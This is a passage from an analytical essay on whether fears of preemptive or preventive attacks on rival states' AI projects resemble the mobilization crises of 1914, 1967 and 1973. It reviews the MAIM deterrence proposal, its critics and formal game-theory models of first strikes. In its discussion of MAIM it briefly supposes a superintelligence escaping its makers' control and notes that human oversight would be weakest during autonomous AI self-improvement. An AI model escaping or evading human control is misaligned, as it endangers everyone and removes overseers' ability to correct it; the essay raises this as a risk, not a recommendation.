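# Where comparisons between AI standoffs and the crises of 1914, 1967 and 1973 break down

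## The comparison and its terms

An AI standoff is a confrontation in which states threaten, or fear, attacks over each other's development of artificial intelligence. Most writing on the subject concerns competition between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists expect that the first state to control such a system would become so powerful that no rival could catch up. If they are right, or if leaders merely believe them, a state that is falling behind has a reason to wreck its rival's AI projects while it still can.

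In a guest commentary for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold described how this fear could feed on itself. Suppose each of two governments suspects that the other is close to superintelligence. Each expects its rival to attack once the rival has the same suspicion, and expects to lose the race if that happens. Attacking first then looks safer, especially if the rival really is close. Each government also knows that the other can reason this way, which makes waiting look even riskier. Fear could start this "preemptive spiral", as Arnold calls it, even if neither government had aggressive aims. He presents it as a possibility, not a forecast.

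The pattern also appears in crises over mobilization, when a country calls up its reserves and moves its army to its war positions. Mobilizing takes days or weeks, so a rival who sees it begin has to decide whether to strike before the army is ready. In 1914 Germany's war plan depended on beating France before Russia's army was ready, and Germany went to war within days of Russia's order to mobilize. In 1967 Egypt moved its army into the Sinai, and Israel struck first. In 1973 Israel saw an Egyptian and Syrian attack coming, decided not to strike first, and was attacked.

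### Attacking first and attacking early

Public debate confuses preemptive attacks with preventive ones. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force by Karl Mueller and four colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the other side is about to strike and that hitting first is better than being hit. The study's archetype is Israel's attack in 1967. In a preventive attack, a state strikes now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The study's examples are Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear facility, and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

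According to the RAND study, a preemptive or preventive attack is more tempting when a state is more certain that its enemy will attack anyway, and when the first-strike advantage is larger. That advantage is how much better the state does by attacking first than by being attacked first. A state considering preemption compares the two outcomes now, while one considering prevention compares today's balance of forces with the balance at whatever later date the enemy would choose. Political effects count as well as military ones. In the study's account, the political drawbacks of striking first in October 1973 outweighed considerable military advantages for Israel.

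A crisis is stable when neither side gains by attacking first. Crisis stability has little to do with goodwill, so a crisis can be unstable even when both governments would prefer peace. A crisis between bitter enemies can be stable if both know that a surprise attack would leave them no better off.

### The MAIM proposal

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The name plays on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

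The first premise is that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of good behaviour, because a state cannot credibly promise not to exploit greater power later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the proposal, gives the example of Russia, which would not be reassured by American promises of peaceful use. Rivals would also be in danger if the project went wrong, because a superintelligence that escaped its makers' control would threaten everyone.

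The remaining premise is that sabotage is feasible. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI laboratories is lax and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

These premises lead to a threat that states will disable a rival's AI projects if they see it reaching for dominance. The means range from covert operations that degrade a training run (the long computation in which a model learns) to physical damage to the infrastructure. A government that expects sabotage should hesitate to seek dominance. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas under MAIM the sabotage comes before any attack, when a rival perceives a project as an imminent threat. Hendrycks and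 Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who did it.

A threat of this kind needs a threshold that triggers it. The proposal's main candidate is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors, not research in which AI merely assists people. Recursion matters to the argument because it could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close, and because human oversight would be weakest while it ran. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that if it went faster, states could agree on earlier red lines with wider margins. They do not want the threshold to be perfectly sharp, and they point out that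 American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without saying exactly how destructive. But they concede that a rival would learn nothing useful from a threshold as vague as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks).

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang paired the threat with measures meant to keep it from getting out of hand:

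- An escalation ladder, a graded series of steps, would let a state signal alarm with minor sabotage before it tried anything worse.
- Governments would site data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one need not kill civilians.
- Transparency and verification, including checks on where hardware is and AI-assisted inspections, would help states tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer services.

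Hendrycks and Khoja also include among the stabilizing measures that a state should avoid hardening its AI projects in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

### Whether the danger lies in MAIM or in the race

The best-known criticism appeared the same month, from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND. Mazarr's later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, restates their main points. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat lacks credibility. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could stop the attack. The three worried most that the doctrine would make each government close to paranoid about the other, unsure when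 the critical moment had come, and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs in the race to superintelligence would push rational states towards early or mistaken attacks with or without MAIM. They say MAIM adds structure through known steps, channels for talking and a habit of verification.

The first half of this reply is convincing, because fear of a rival's progress drives Arnold's spiral, and no policy paper created that fear. The second half assumes without showing that announcing a readiness to sabotage calms a rival more than it alarms it. The spiral starts when a government expects an attack, and a declared policy of attacking is a good reason to expect one. Mazarr supports this point with the Cold War record. He argues that nuclear peace came from second-strike capability, meaning forces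 that survive an attack and can still retaliate, which left neither side anything to gain from striking first. MAIM "inverts" that logic by building the first strike into the system.

The two camps therefore give opposite advice about defence. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their AI infrastructure until attacking it is pointless. He also wants the United States and China to commit formally not to preempt each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that keeping projects visible and vulnerable holds bids for dominance in check, and that a rival that hardens its sites while refusing to negotiate has confirmed its belligerent intentions. Which position is closer to right depends largely on how much an attacker would gain by moving first.

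### Preemption or prevention

Writers in this debate also disagree about what to call such an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "represents AI preemption" and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They reserve "preventive war" for the outright war that a state with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might choose if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), calls preventive attack the pathway to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. He defines such an attack as any attempt to halt or impede a rival's real or imagined progress, whether by missile, cyberattack, sabotage or assassination. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, likewise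 ask whether AGI could lead states to start preventive wars, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to others.

The standard definitions favour Mueller's view. An attack on a nuclear programme that has yet to produce a weapon is the textbook case of prevention, which is how the RAND study classified the Osirak raid, so the Iranian parallel counts against Hendrycks and Khoja's preferred label, preemption. They argue, however, that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. Disabling a recursion is preemption if starting one is like launching missiles, but prevention if it is like building a reactor. The disagreement is about how soon, and how surely, the capability would lead to domination.

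International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence and usually rejects a preventive one, according to RAND. *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (Gray, 2007) contrasts two American lawyers who drew that boundary in different places. Daniel Webster held in 1842 that a threat justified striking first only if it was so imminent that it left no time for other measures. Elihu Root argued in 1914 for acting early enough to take precautions, which in Gray's reading legalized prevention under another name. Gray considers preventive action "legal enough", and he admits that this leaves no legal constraint on a state's resort to force. Few governments would want to defend that position openly, so one that had sabotaged a foreign data centre would have good reason to call the attack preemptive.

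Time pressure matters more than law in the comparison with 1914, 1967 and 1973. Gray argues that a preemptor has no choice but to act fast, because the enemy has already decided on war, whereas a preventive war is "a war of discretion". The attacker in a preventive war chooses when to strike, and the more distant the danger, the more guesswork goes into the decision. Being able to choose the timing leaves room for diplomacy, better intelligence and second thoughts, which were all scarce in the last days of July 1914. If attacks on AI projects are preventive, they lack much of the urgency that the comparison with mobilization suggests.

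Preventive motives can lead to preemption. A state that fears its rival's future power may consider a preventive attack. If the rival learns of this and expects to be hit, it may consider striking first, which is preemption in the strict sense. Mueller allows for that second step in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He writes that one way to protect an AI programme is to destroy the adversary's means of attacking it, and that "preemptive" is the more accurate word when the aim is to strike before the adversary does. Arnold's spiral combines the two motives but does not specify what the first strike would hit. The target matters because destroying a rival's data centres would slow its AI work but would not disarm the missile crews and hackers who could respond in kind.

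AI sites could also come under attack in a war that began over something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to escalate into war, and Mueller notes that either side in such a war might try to coerce or weaken the other by striking its AI sector. This danger does not depend on a race to strike before the other side's AI matures.

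### Why mobilization, when most writers choose nuclear weapons

Explicit comparisons between AI development and mobilization are hard to find. Arnold, Hendrycks and Khoja, and Mazarr in his later essay never mention 1914, 1967 or 1973, even where their reasoning closely resembles accounts of those crises. The usual reference point is the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War:

- Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, take their inspiration from the developments that stabilized that rivalry, and recommend a more resilient AI sector.
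- Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from the analogy with the development of nuclear weapons and borrows the game theory that grew up around them.
- *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the nuclear standoff as a contrast. Its model assumes that the first state to build an aligned AGI dominates the loser completely, so nobody is left to threaten a second strike.

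An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also argues that the logic of mutual assured destruction breaks down in an AGI race. But it uses "preemption" in yet another sense, to mean releasing an unfinished and unsafe AGI before a rival can release one. That scenario involves no attack. The danger is haste, which readers can easily mistake for the fear of a first strike.

Mobilization is worth considering as an alternative to MAD as a comparison for an AI build-up. MAD describes two arsenals that already exist, whereas the fear about AI concerns a capability still being built, which a rival might stop before it is finished. A mobilizing army presents the same problem because it is weaker today than it will be when it is ready, and everyone knows it.

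Four differences might still break the comparison. Each is a claim that evidence could overturn.

1. **AI build-ups are slow, commercial and continuous.** Governments ordered mobilizations, which ran to a timetable and ended with an army in position. Companies build data centres over years, largely to sell services, and no date marks the work as complete. If this is right, no deadline forces a rival's hand. A recursion that squeezed the decisive stretch into a few weeks would bring the deadline back.
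2. **Progress is hard to see.** Troop trains and called-up reservists are difficult to hide, whereas a better training method can sit unnoticed on a server. It is unclear which way this cuts. A government that sees less has fewer occasions for alarm, but it also has less to reassure it.
3. **A first move wins no battle.** Israel's opening strike in 1967 crippled the air force that could have hit back. Sabotaging a training run costs the victim time and money and leaves its armed forces intact. The claim fails if a delay of some months at the right moment would settle who gets superintelligence first.
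4. **The targets are infrastructure and not armies.** Data centres, power stations and chip factories mostly belong to companies, stand on home soil and have civilians working in them. A government might see an attack on them as something short of war and so be readier to order it, while the victim might regard it as worse than a clash between soldiers at a border.

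## When striking first pays in formal models

Arnold's spiral, in which each government attacks because it expects the other to, is an old problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others will choose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, gave it its classic form in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a householder with a gun who comes face to face with an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he expects the other to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

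Schelling asked whether such fears could reinforce each other if both players were rational. He scored peace at 1 for each player, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. With these scores, neither player has a reason to start a war. He then assumed a known probability that each player would attack anyway, because of irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war.

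Suppose the rival attacks with probability P. A player who attacks gains 0.5 if the rival was holding back, for an average payoff of 0.5(1 − P). A player who waits, and makes no mistakes of its own, gets 1 if the rival holds back and −0.5 if it attacks, for an average of (1 − P) − 0.5P. Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. In general, P must stay below 1 minus the value of a successful surprise, so if a surprise were worth only 0.1, peace would be stable for any P below 0.9.

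The players' fears of each other do not compound. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4. Both players can see that this risk is too small to make either of them attack in self-defence, so further rounds of "he thinks I think" don't change their decisions. If the probability is high enough to make even one player attack in self-defence, both attack at once, and the chance of an attack jumps from the background risk to certainty.

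This result counts against the purest version of Arnold's spiral, but Schelling found two ways a spiral can still arise. First, if fright makes a person more likely to fire without deciding to, each person's fright increases the other's. Second, even calm governments can enter a spiral if their warning systems make mistakes. Each government has to choose how much evidence it needs before it treats a signal as an attack. If it requires less, it misses fewer real attacks but reacts to more false alarms. As its fear grows, it requires less evidence and becomes more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to require less too. Depending on the numbers, this process either stabilizes or keeps escalating. Even when it stabilizes, both sides would be safer if they both required more evidence.

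An agreement to that effect would be hard to check, because the sensitivity depends partly on how long officials will wait to be sure, which inspectors can't observe. Schelling suggested changing the hardware instead. A rich state might pay to improve its rival's warning system, or visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise. An agency trying to judge whether a rival's new data centre is running an intelligence recursion would also have to decide how much evidence to require before acting, so Arnold's spiral is plausible to the extent that such judgments are prone to error.

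### The gain from going first

Schelling's players both like peace best. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, doubted that two such states would often fail to coordinate, since they could talk to each other. He studied a harder case, in which each of two gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back. Both prefer living in peace to a gunfight, but without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who is killed cannot retaliate later.

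The model has two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 in total. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. Fearon's assumptions are these:

- Each state acts as a single decision-maker and is risk-neutral, so that an even chance of the whole prize is worth the same to it as half the prize for certain.
- The states can divide the prize in any proportion, and the winner of a war takes all of it.
- A wins with probability p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does, and p_f is the larger.
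- War costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever starts it.
- Both states know all these numbers, either can attack at any time, and no outside power enforces agreements.

If A attacks, it can expect p_f − c_A. It will therefore keep the peace only if its share is at least that large:

x ≥ p_f − c_A

If B attacks, B wins with probability 1 − p_s and pays c_B, so B keeps the peace only if 1 − x ≥ 1 − p_s − c_B. Rearranged, that puts a ceiling on A's share:

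x ≤ p_s + c_B

Some division satisfies both states only if the floor is no higher than the ceiling, which gives Fearon's condition:

p_f − p_s ≤ c_A + c_B

No peaceful division is safe from attack when the first-strike advantage exceeds the total cost of war. Suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, so the first-strike advantage is 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, A insists on a share of at least 0.6 but B will concede at most 0.5, so no division is safe. If war costs each side 0.2, A needs only 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.6, so any division in that range keeps the peace.

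In the first case too, some peaceful divisions are better for both states than war, since war destroys value and they can't both strike first. But whatever the states agree to, at least one of them does better by breaking the agreement.

The costs of war are expressed as a fraction of the value at stake. If that value doubles and the damage from war stays the same, costs of 0.2 become 0.1, and the bargain in the example disappears even though neither side has added weapons. A belief that superintelligence will decide the future of every state could have this effect, because leaders who held it would accept losses that they would refuse in a dispute over tariffs.

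"Offensive advantage" can also have other meanings, with different effects. If attacking merely takes fewer lives and resources than defending, the range of workable bargains narrows, but Fearon found no commitment problem like the gunslingers'. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less so, war becomes less attractive to states that care mainly about survival, and the range can widen. Faster or more destructive weapons therefore make a crisis unstable only if the order of attack changes who wins.

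Fearon thought that first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by narrowing the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, which leaves less room for other mistakes. He did not think they often eliminate that range, even in July 1914. To show that it will fight, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilizing. When the range is already narrow, a few such signals can commit both sides to war.

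### When power shifts between rounds

The condition above compares two attacks that could happen today, but a model of preventive attack must also include the future. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) gives a general model in which a rising state cannot appease a declining one because it cannot commit to continuing its concessions once it is strong.

Here the prize yields a benefit of 1 in every round, for ever. These are the assumptions:

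- A benefit in the next round counts for a fraction δ of the same benefit now, so a patient state has a δ close to 1.
- War can come in any round. It settles who owns the prize for good and destroys a fraction d of the yield in that round and every later one.
- The rising state would win with probability p in the first round and p + Δ from the second round on.
- Both states are risk-neutral and know all of this, and neither can bind itself to a future division.
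- The declining state proposes the division in each round, and nobody can hand over more than that round's whole yield.

By fighting at once, the declining state expects

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first round is everything, worth 1. From then on it has to leave the rising state at least what that state could win by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d) a round. Waiting is therefore worth at most

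1 + δ[1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

Multiply both expressions by 1 − δ and let δ approach 1, meaning that the states become very patient. Fighting is then better if (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to Powell's condition:

Δ(1 − d) > d

War follows if the shift in power, multiplied by the share of the yield that would survive a war, exceeds the share that would be destroyed. If war destroys a tenth of the yield, a shift of more than about 0.11 leads to war.

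A numerical example shows why spreading out a shift in power can help. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.6, war destroys a tenth of the yield, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The whole future is then worth 10, and the declining state can get 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4 by fighting immediately. The table gives the most it could keep by waiting if the shift of 0.2 comes in one step, and if it comes in four steps of 0.05.

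| Round | One step: rising state's chance of winning | One step: declining state keeps | Four steps: rising state's chance of winning | Four steps: declining state keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 5 onwards | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Value of waiting | | 5.14 | | 6.36 |

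If power shifts in a single step, waiting is worth at most 5.14 to the declining state, so it fights. The rising state can offer only one round's yield before it becomes strong, and that isn't enough to prevent war. If power shifts in four steps, the rising state has four rounds in which to make large concessions. It accepts almost nothing for a while because it will get more later as it grows stronger. Waiting is then worth 6.36, more than fighting, and it remains the better choice in every later round. If the rising state makes the offers, as in Fearon's version, the amounts change, but the declining state still fights only in the first case.

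Slow shifts can also lead to war. If the four steps of 0.05 stay the same but each round counts for 0.98 of the one before, the whole future is worth 50. Fighting at once yields 27, while waiting yields at most about 25.1, because four generous rounds are a small part of such a long future. The states go to war even though no single step comes near 0.11. Powell's condition is therefore sufficient for war but not necessary. Krainin (2015) proved a condition under which slow but persistent shifts cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. A long, gradual AI build-up removes the deadline for striking first, but governments may still have a motive to do so, especially if they think in decades.

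Fearon's own model of preventive war gives a more extreme result because it treats the loss from war as happening only once. The declining state, B, attacks if δp_2 − p_1 > c_B(1 − δ)², where p_1 and p_2 are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift in power, and c_B is B's loss from war. As the states become very patient, the right side approaches zero, and any shift is enough to make B attack. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys part of the prize, so the losses still matter to very patient states. This seems more realistic for a war between nuclear powers.

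In both versions, the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack. Fearon stressed that it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. A Chinese or American promise never to use superintelligence as a weapon would therefore leave much of this fear in place, even if the other side believed it. Fearon also argued that a rising state may do better by giving away some sources of its new strength if doing so keeps its rival from attacking. European powers did something similar when they let rivals take territory to balance their own gains.

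Powell brought preemption into the same framework. A state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike first, which lowers its own chances of winning just as new weapons for the rival would. In his version of the first-strike problem, bargaining fails if (p_f − p_s)(1 − d) > d. With the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, that means war if fighting would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize. Preemption and prevention remain different decisions for a government, but both arise because waiting would weaken it and no promise can make up for that loss.

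### When the rival's investment is hidden

In Powell's model, the rising state grows stronger whatever either side does. Debs and Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state chooses to make. This changes the result, because the threat of preventive war deters a perfectly transparent investment and peace holds. If an investment can go undetected, a state may be tempted to present its new power as an accomplished fact, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence of one.

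We can extend the one-step example to show both halves of the argument, though the figures are not Debs and Monteiro's. Suppose the potential riser can choose to invest, at some cost. If it doesn't, it gets 3.6 over the whole future and its rival gets 6.4. If it invests openly, the rival attacks, because attacking gives it 5.4 and holding back gives it 5.14. War leaves the investor with 3.6 minus the money it spent, so investing openly is pointless.

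Hidden investment leaves the investor much better off, with 5.22, because the rival keeps offering the old terms for a round before discovering that it faces a stronger state. The rival gets 6.4 by waiting if there is no secret programme and 4.78 if there is one. Attacking yields 5.4 either way, so the rival should attack once it puts the probability of a secret programme above about 62 per cent, even though there may still be an almost 40 per cent chance that none exists.

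MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying visible, looks like an attempt to create the transparent case. By Debs and Monteiro's logic, it could work if governments could see a bid for dominance, but the same readiness to attack would be dangerous if they could not. Their abstract case leaves aside the difficulty of backing down. A government can cancel a weapons programme when a rival threatens war over it, but it would have a harder time halting commercial investment by several companies, much of it useful for ordinary business, and proving to the rival that the investment had stopped.

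### Models of the AI race

Game theorists have also written models specifically for AI, and in several of these no player attacks another. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by the finance scholar David Tan that first appeared in December 2025, models two players deciding when to deploy an AGI that might be unsafe. The first to deploy a working system takes everything, while a failure ruins both players. Tan's main result is that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy.

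A simplified version shows why. Suppose a successful launch is worth 10 to whoever launches first and nothing to the other, any launch has an even chance of causing ruin, and ruin is worth −100 to each player. Launching first is then worth 5 − 50 = −45, and letting the rival launch is worth 0 − 50 = −50. Launching first has a large expected loss, but a smaller one than letting the rival launch. If ruin is worth −1,000, the figures become −495 and −500, and the difference is still 5. Tan calls the set of conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because more launches have an expected loss while the advantage of launching first stays the same. He expects even a smaller disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race.

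The arithmetic depends partly on the rival being about to launch anyway. If neither side launches, both get 0, which beats −45, so two players who trusted each other would wait. A 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, reaches that more hopeful result. In it, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that they model the choice before the race begins, whereas he models a race already under way. The distinction is fair, but it means he assumes the rival's haste instead of deriving it.

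For launching first to pay, the risk also has to be the same whoever launches. If the rival would launch later, after more safety work, with a 0.3 chance of ruin instead of 0.5, letting it go first is worth −30 and waiting is the better choice. The loser also has to get close to nothing. The more of the prize the second mover can expect, the less reason there is to hurry, which is why Tan proposes prize-sharing as a remedy. His other remedy is private liability, a penalty that falls only on the player that launches. He calculates that it would have to be twice the loss one player suffers from ruin. A credible threat of sabotage would also deter launching by penalizing only the launcher, which is roughly how MAIM is meant to work.

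*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) deals more directly with the fear of attack. It argues that the premises of the case for an American race to superintelligence imply that China and Russia would have a reason to attack the project. Advocates of the race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. A state could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals had missed the importance of superintelligence, if it could keep the project secret, or if the rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman rule out the first possibility by assumption and think secrecy unlikely at the scale required.

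They don't claim that the premises are true, but they specify what would have to hold. Superintelligence would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military power, because if the improvement were gradual, rivals could keep rough parity by developing their own systems. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because the advantage would not be decisive if a nuclear state could still retaliate after its rival had built superintelligence.

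In Powell's model, a great deal depends on that last condition. Suppose two states are equally strong, one will be certain to win a war in the next round, and δ is still 0.9. If the winner could then disarm its rival without any losses, the rival would get at most 1 by waiting. It should attack now unless war would destroy more than 80 per cent of everything at stake. Suppose instead that a later war would be as destructive as one today, and that the leader would make concessions to avoid it. The rival should then wait if war would destroy more than about 29 per cent. A nuclear exchange would surely destroy more than 29 per cent, and might destroy more than 80 per cent. The winner-takes-all assumption favours attack mainly because it removes the loser's ability to hurt the winner, and a lead in AI research does not do that by itself.

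Katzke and Futerman consider a limited attack more likely than a large one. A state might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories and hope that the fighting stayed small. In Powell's model, low expected losses make a preventive attack rational, so, as Katzke and Futerman point out, the availability of milder weapons could make an attack more likely.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence creates a "trust dilemma", in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they expect others to. A reliable way of verifying restraint would therefore be enough to stop them from racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose whether to race or pause, and their incentives depend on the gap in capability between them. The leader may be able to pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut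 corners to catch up.

"Moving first" therefore has two meanings in this literature. For Schelling, Fearon and Powell it means attacking. For Tan it means launching a system, and in models of racing and pausing it means continuing development. Katzke and Futerman connect the two, since one state's racing gives another its reason to attack. The distinction matters because the same facts can raise one danger while lowering the other. A rival that is almost level may see no need to attack, because it could still win, but the temptation to launch too early should be strongest in a close race. A large lead might let the leader slow down while giving the laggard its best reason for sabotage.

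### What a mobilization crisis needs

Four conditions have to hold together before an AI standoff resembles a crisis over mobilization.

In these models, striking first pays only if power shifts in a step so large, relative to what a war would destroy, that the rising state cannot make up for it with concessions in the time available. An army that becomes ready in two weeks can meet that condition. A lead in AI that grows a little each year might still produce a preventive war between patient rivals, but it would not force an immediate decision.

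The rival has to see the step begin, which tells it that a crisis has started and that its time to act is limited. Visibility helps to keep the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model, but a threat can deter a visible build-up only if the state building up is able and willing to stop. A government that has mobilized because it fears attack may be neither. Hidden progress creates a different danger, an attack on suspicion that could come at any time or never.

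Striking first must also bring an advantage over striking second. This advantage, the gap between p_f and p_s in Fearon's condition, is easy to confuse with the value of the prize. A state may believe superintelligence is worth almost any sacrifice and still have no reason to hurry its attack if attacking next month would work just as well.

Finally, the attack has to destroy targets whose loss weakens the enemy's own attack, such as aircraft on a runway or an army still boarding its trains. Otherwise striking first does little to protect the attacker. A state that has lost its data centres can still wreck its rival's with missiles and malware kept elsewhere. Who strikes first then makes little difference to the result, so p_f and p_s are nearly equal and even modest war costs leave room for a bargain. Either state might still attack to slow its rival's research, but it would gain nothing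 by attacking an hour before the other did.

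## What happened in 1914, 1967 and 1973

Strategists took much of their idea of preemption from July 1914, though historians still disagree about how well that crisis fits it. The 1967 and 1973 crises are useful to compare because Israel faced much the same choice in both but struck first only in 1967.

### Trains, timetables and Liège

Most soldiers in the continental armies of 1914 were reservists living as civilians. When mobilized, they reported to their depots, drew weapons and boarded trains that ran to timetables prepared years ahead. An army could multiply its strength within about two weeks.

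Germany faced France in the west and Russia in the east, which together outnumbered it, and its one advantage was speed. The German war plan, named after General Alfred von Schlieffen, sent most of the army through Belgium to beat France within weeks, while a small force held the east. Trains would then carry the army back to fight Russia. The plan depended on Russia being slow to prepare. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not match it brought Germany closer to having to split its army and give up hope of a quick victory in France.

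The 1914 crisis started with the assassination of the Austrian heir, Franz Ferdinand, on 28 June. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, which Russia protected, and with German backing sent it an ultimatum on 23 July. The great powers had usually settled such crises by conference and mediation, as 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* notes, but this time the military steps came faster than the diplomatic ones.

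| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25–26 July | Russia orders preliminary mobilization measures in secret. France begins its own and extends them over the next days. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. |
| 30 July, 6 p.m. | Russia orders full mobilization. |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders full mobilization. Germany confirms the Russian order at 11.45 a.m. and orders preliminary mobilization at 1 p.m. |
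| 1 August | Germany and France order full mobilization. German troops enter Luxembourg. |

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, compared when governments gave their orders in 1914 with when their rivals found out. Governments usually saw signs of a secret mobilization within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two, so a state that mobilized first could hope for a lead of two to four days at most.

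Many leaders thought that such a lead could decide the war. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, expected to lose East and West Prussia, and perhaps more, if Germany failed to keep pace with Russia. But Erich von Falkenhayn, the Prussian war minister, seems to have thought that Germany could start two or three days after Russia and still finish sooner. At other times, he wanted to move first.

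A lead of a few days helps only if the rival does not notice at once. Russian officers remembered that Austria-Hungary had secretly mobilized on their border in 1912 and that Russian intelligence had missed it. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed that Russia could also mobilize in secret. The historian Luigi Albertini, whom Van Evera cites, describes the astonishment at the Russian foreign ministry when the German ambassador walked in holding one of the red posters announcing the call-up. Van Evera identified five steps that might have been preemptive, and governments tried to hide four of them. He concluded that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

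Unlike other countries, Germany could not mobilize and then wait. Its plan depended on capturing the railway junction at Liège in Belgium with its bridges and tunnels intact. The army could do this only by surprise, before the Belgians fortified the ground between the forts, so special units of the standing army were to cross the border as soon as mobilization began. The generals kept this part of the plan so secret that Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was bargaining over mobilization without knowing that Germany's would begin with an attack on a neutral country.

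The Russian plan was rigid in another way. Russia's ministers announced a partial mobilization to put pressure on Austria-Hungary alone. Their generals then told them that no plan for one existed, and that improvising would disrupt the railways and leave the country unable to mobilize against Germany. The ministers had to choose between full mobilization and retreat. Van Evera suspects that the generals exaggerated the difficulty because they thought a partial mobilization was dangerous in any case. Russian war plans were also entirely offensive, so the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, could not ask Russia to limit itself to purely defensive preparations.

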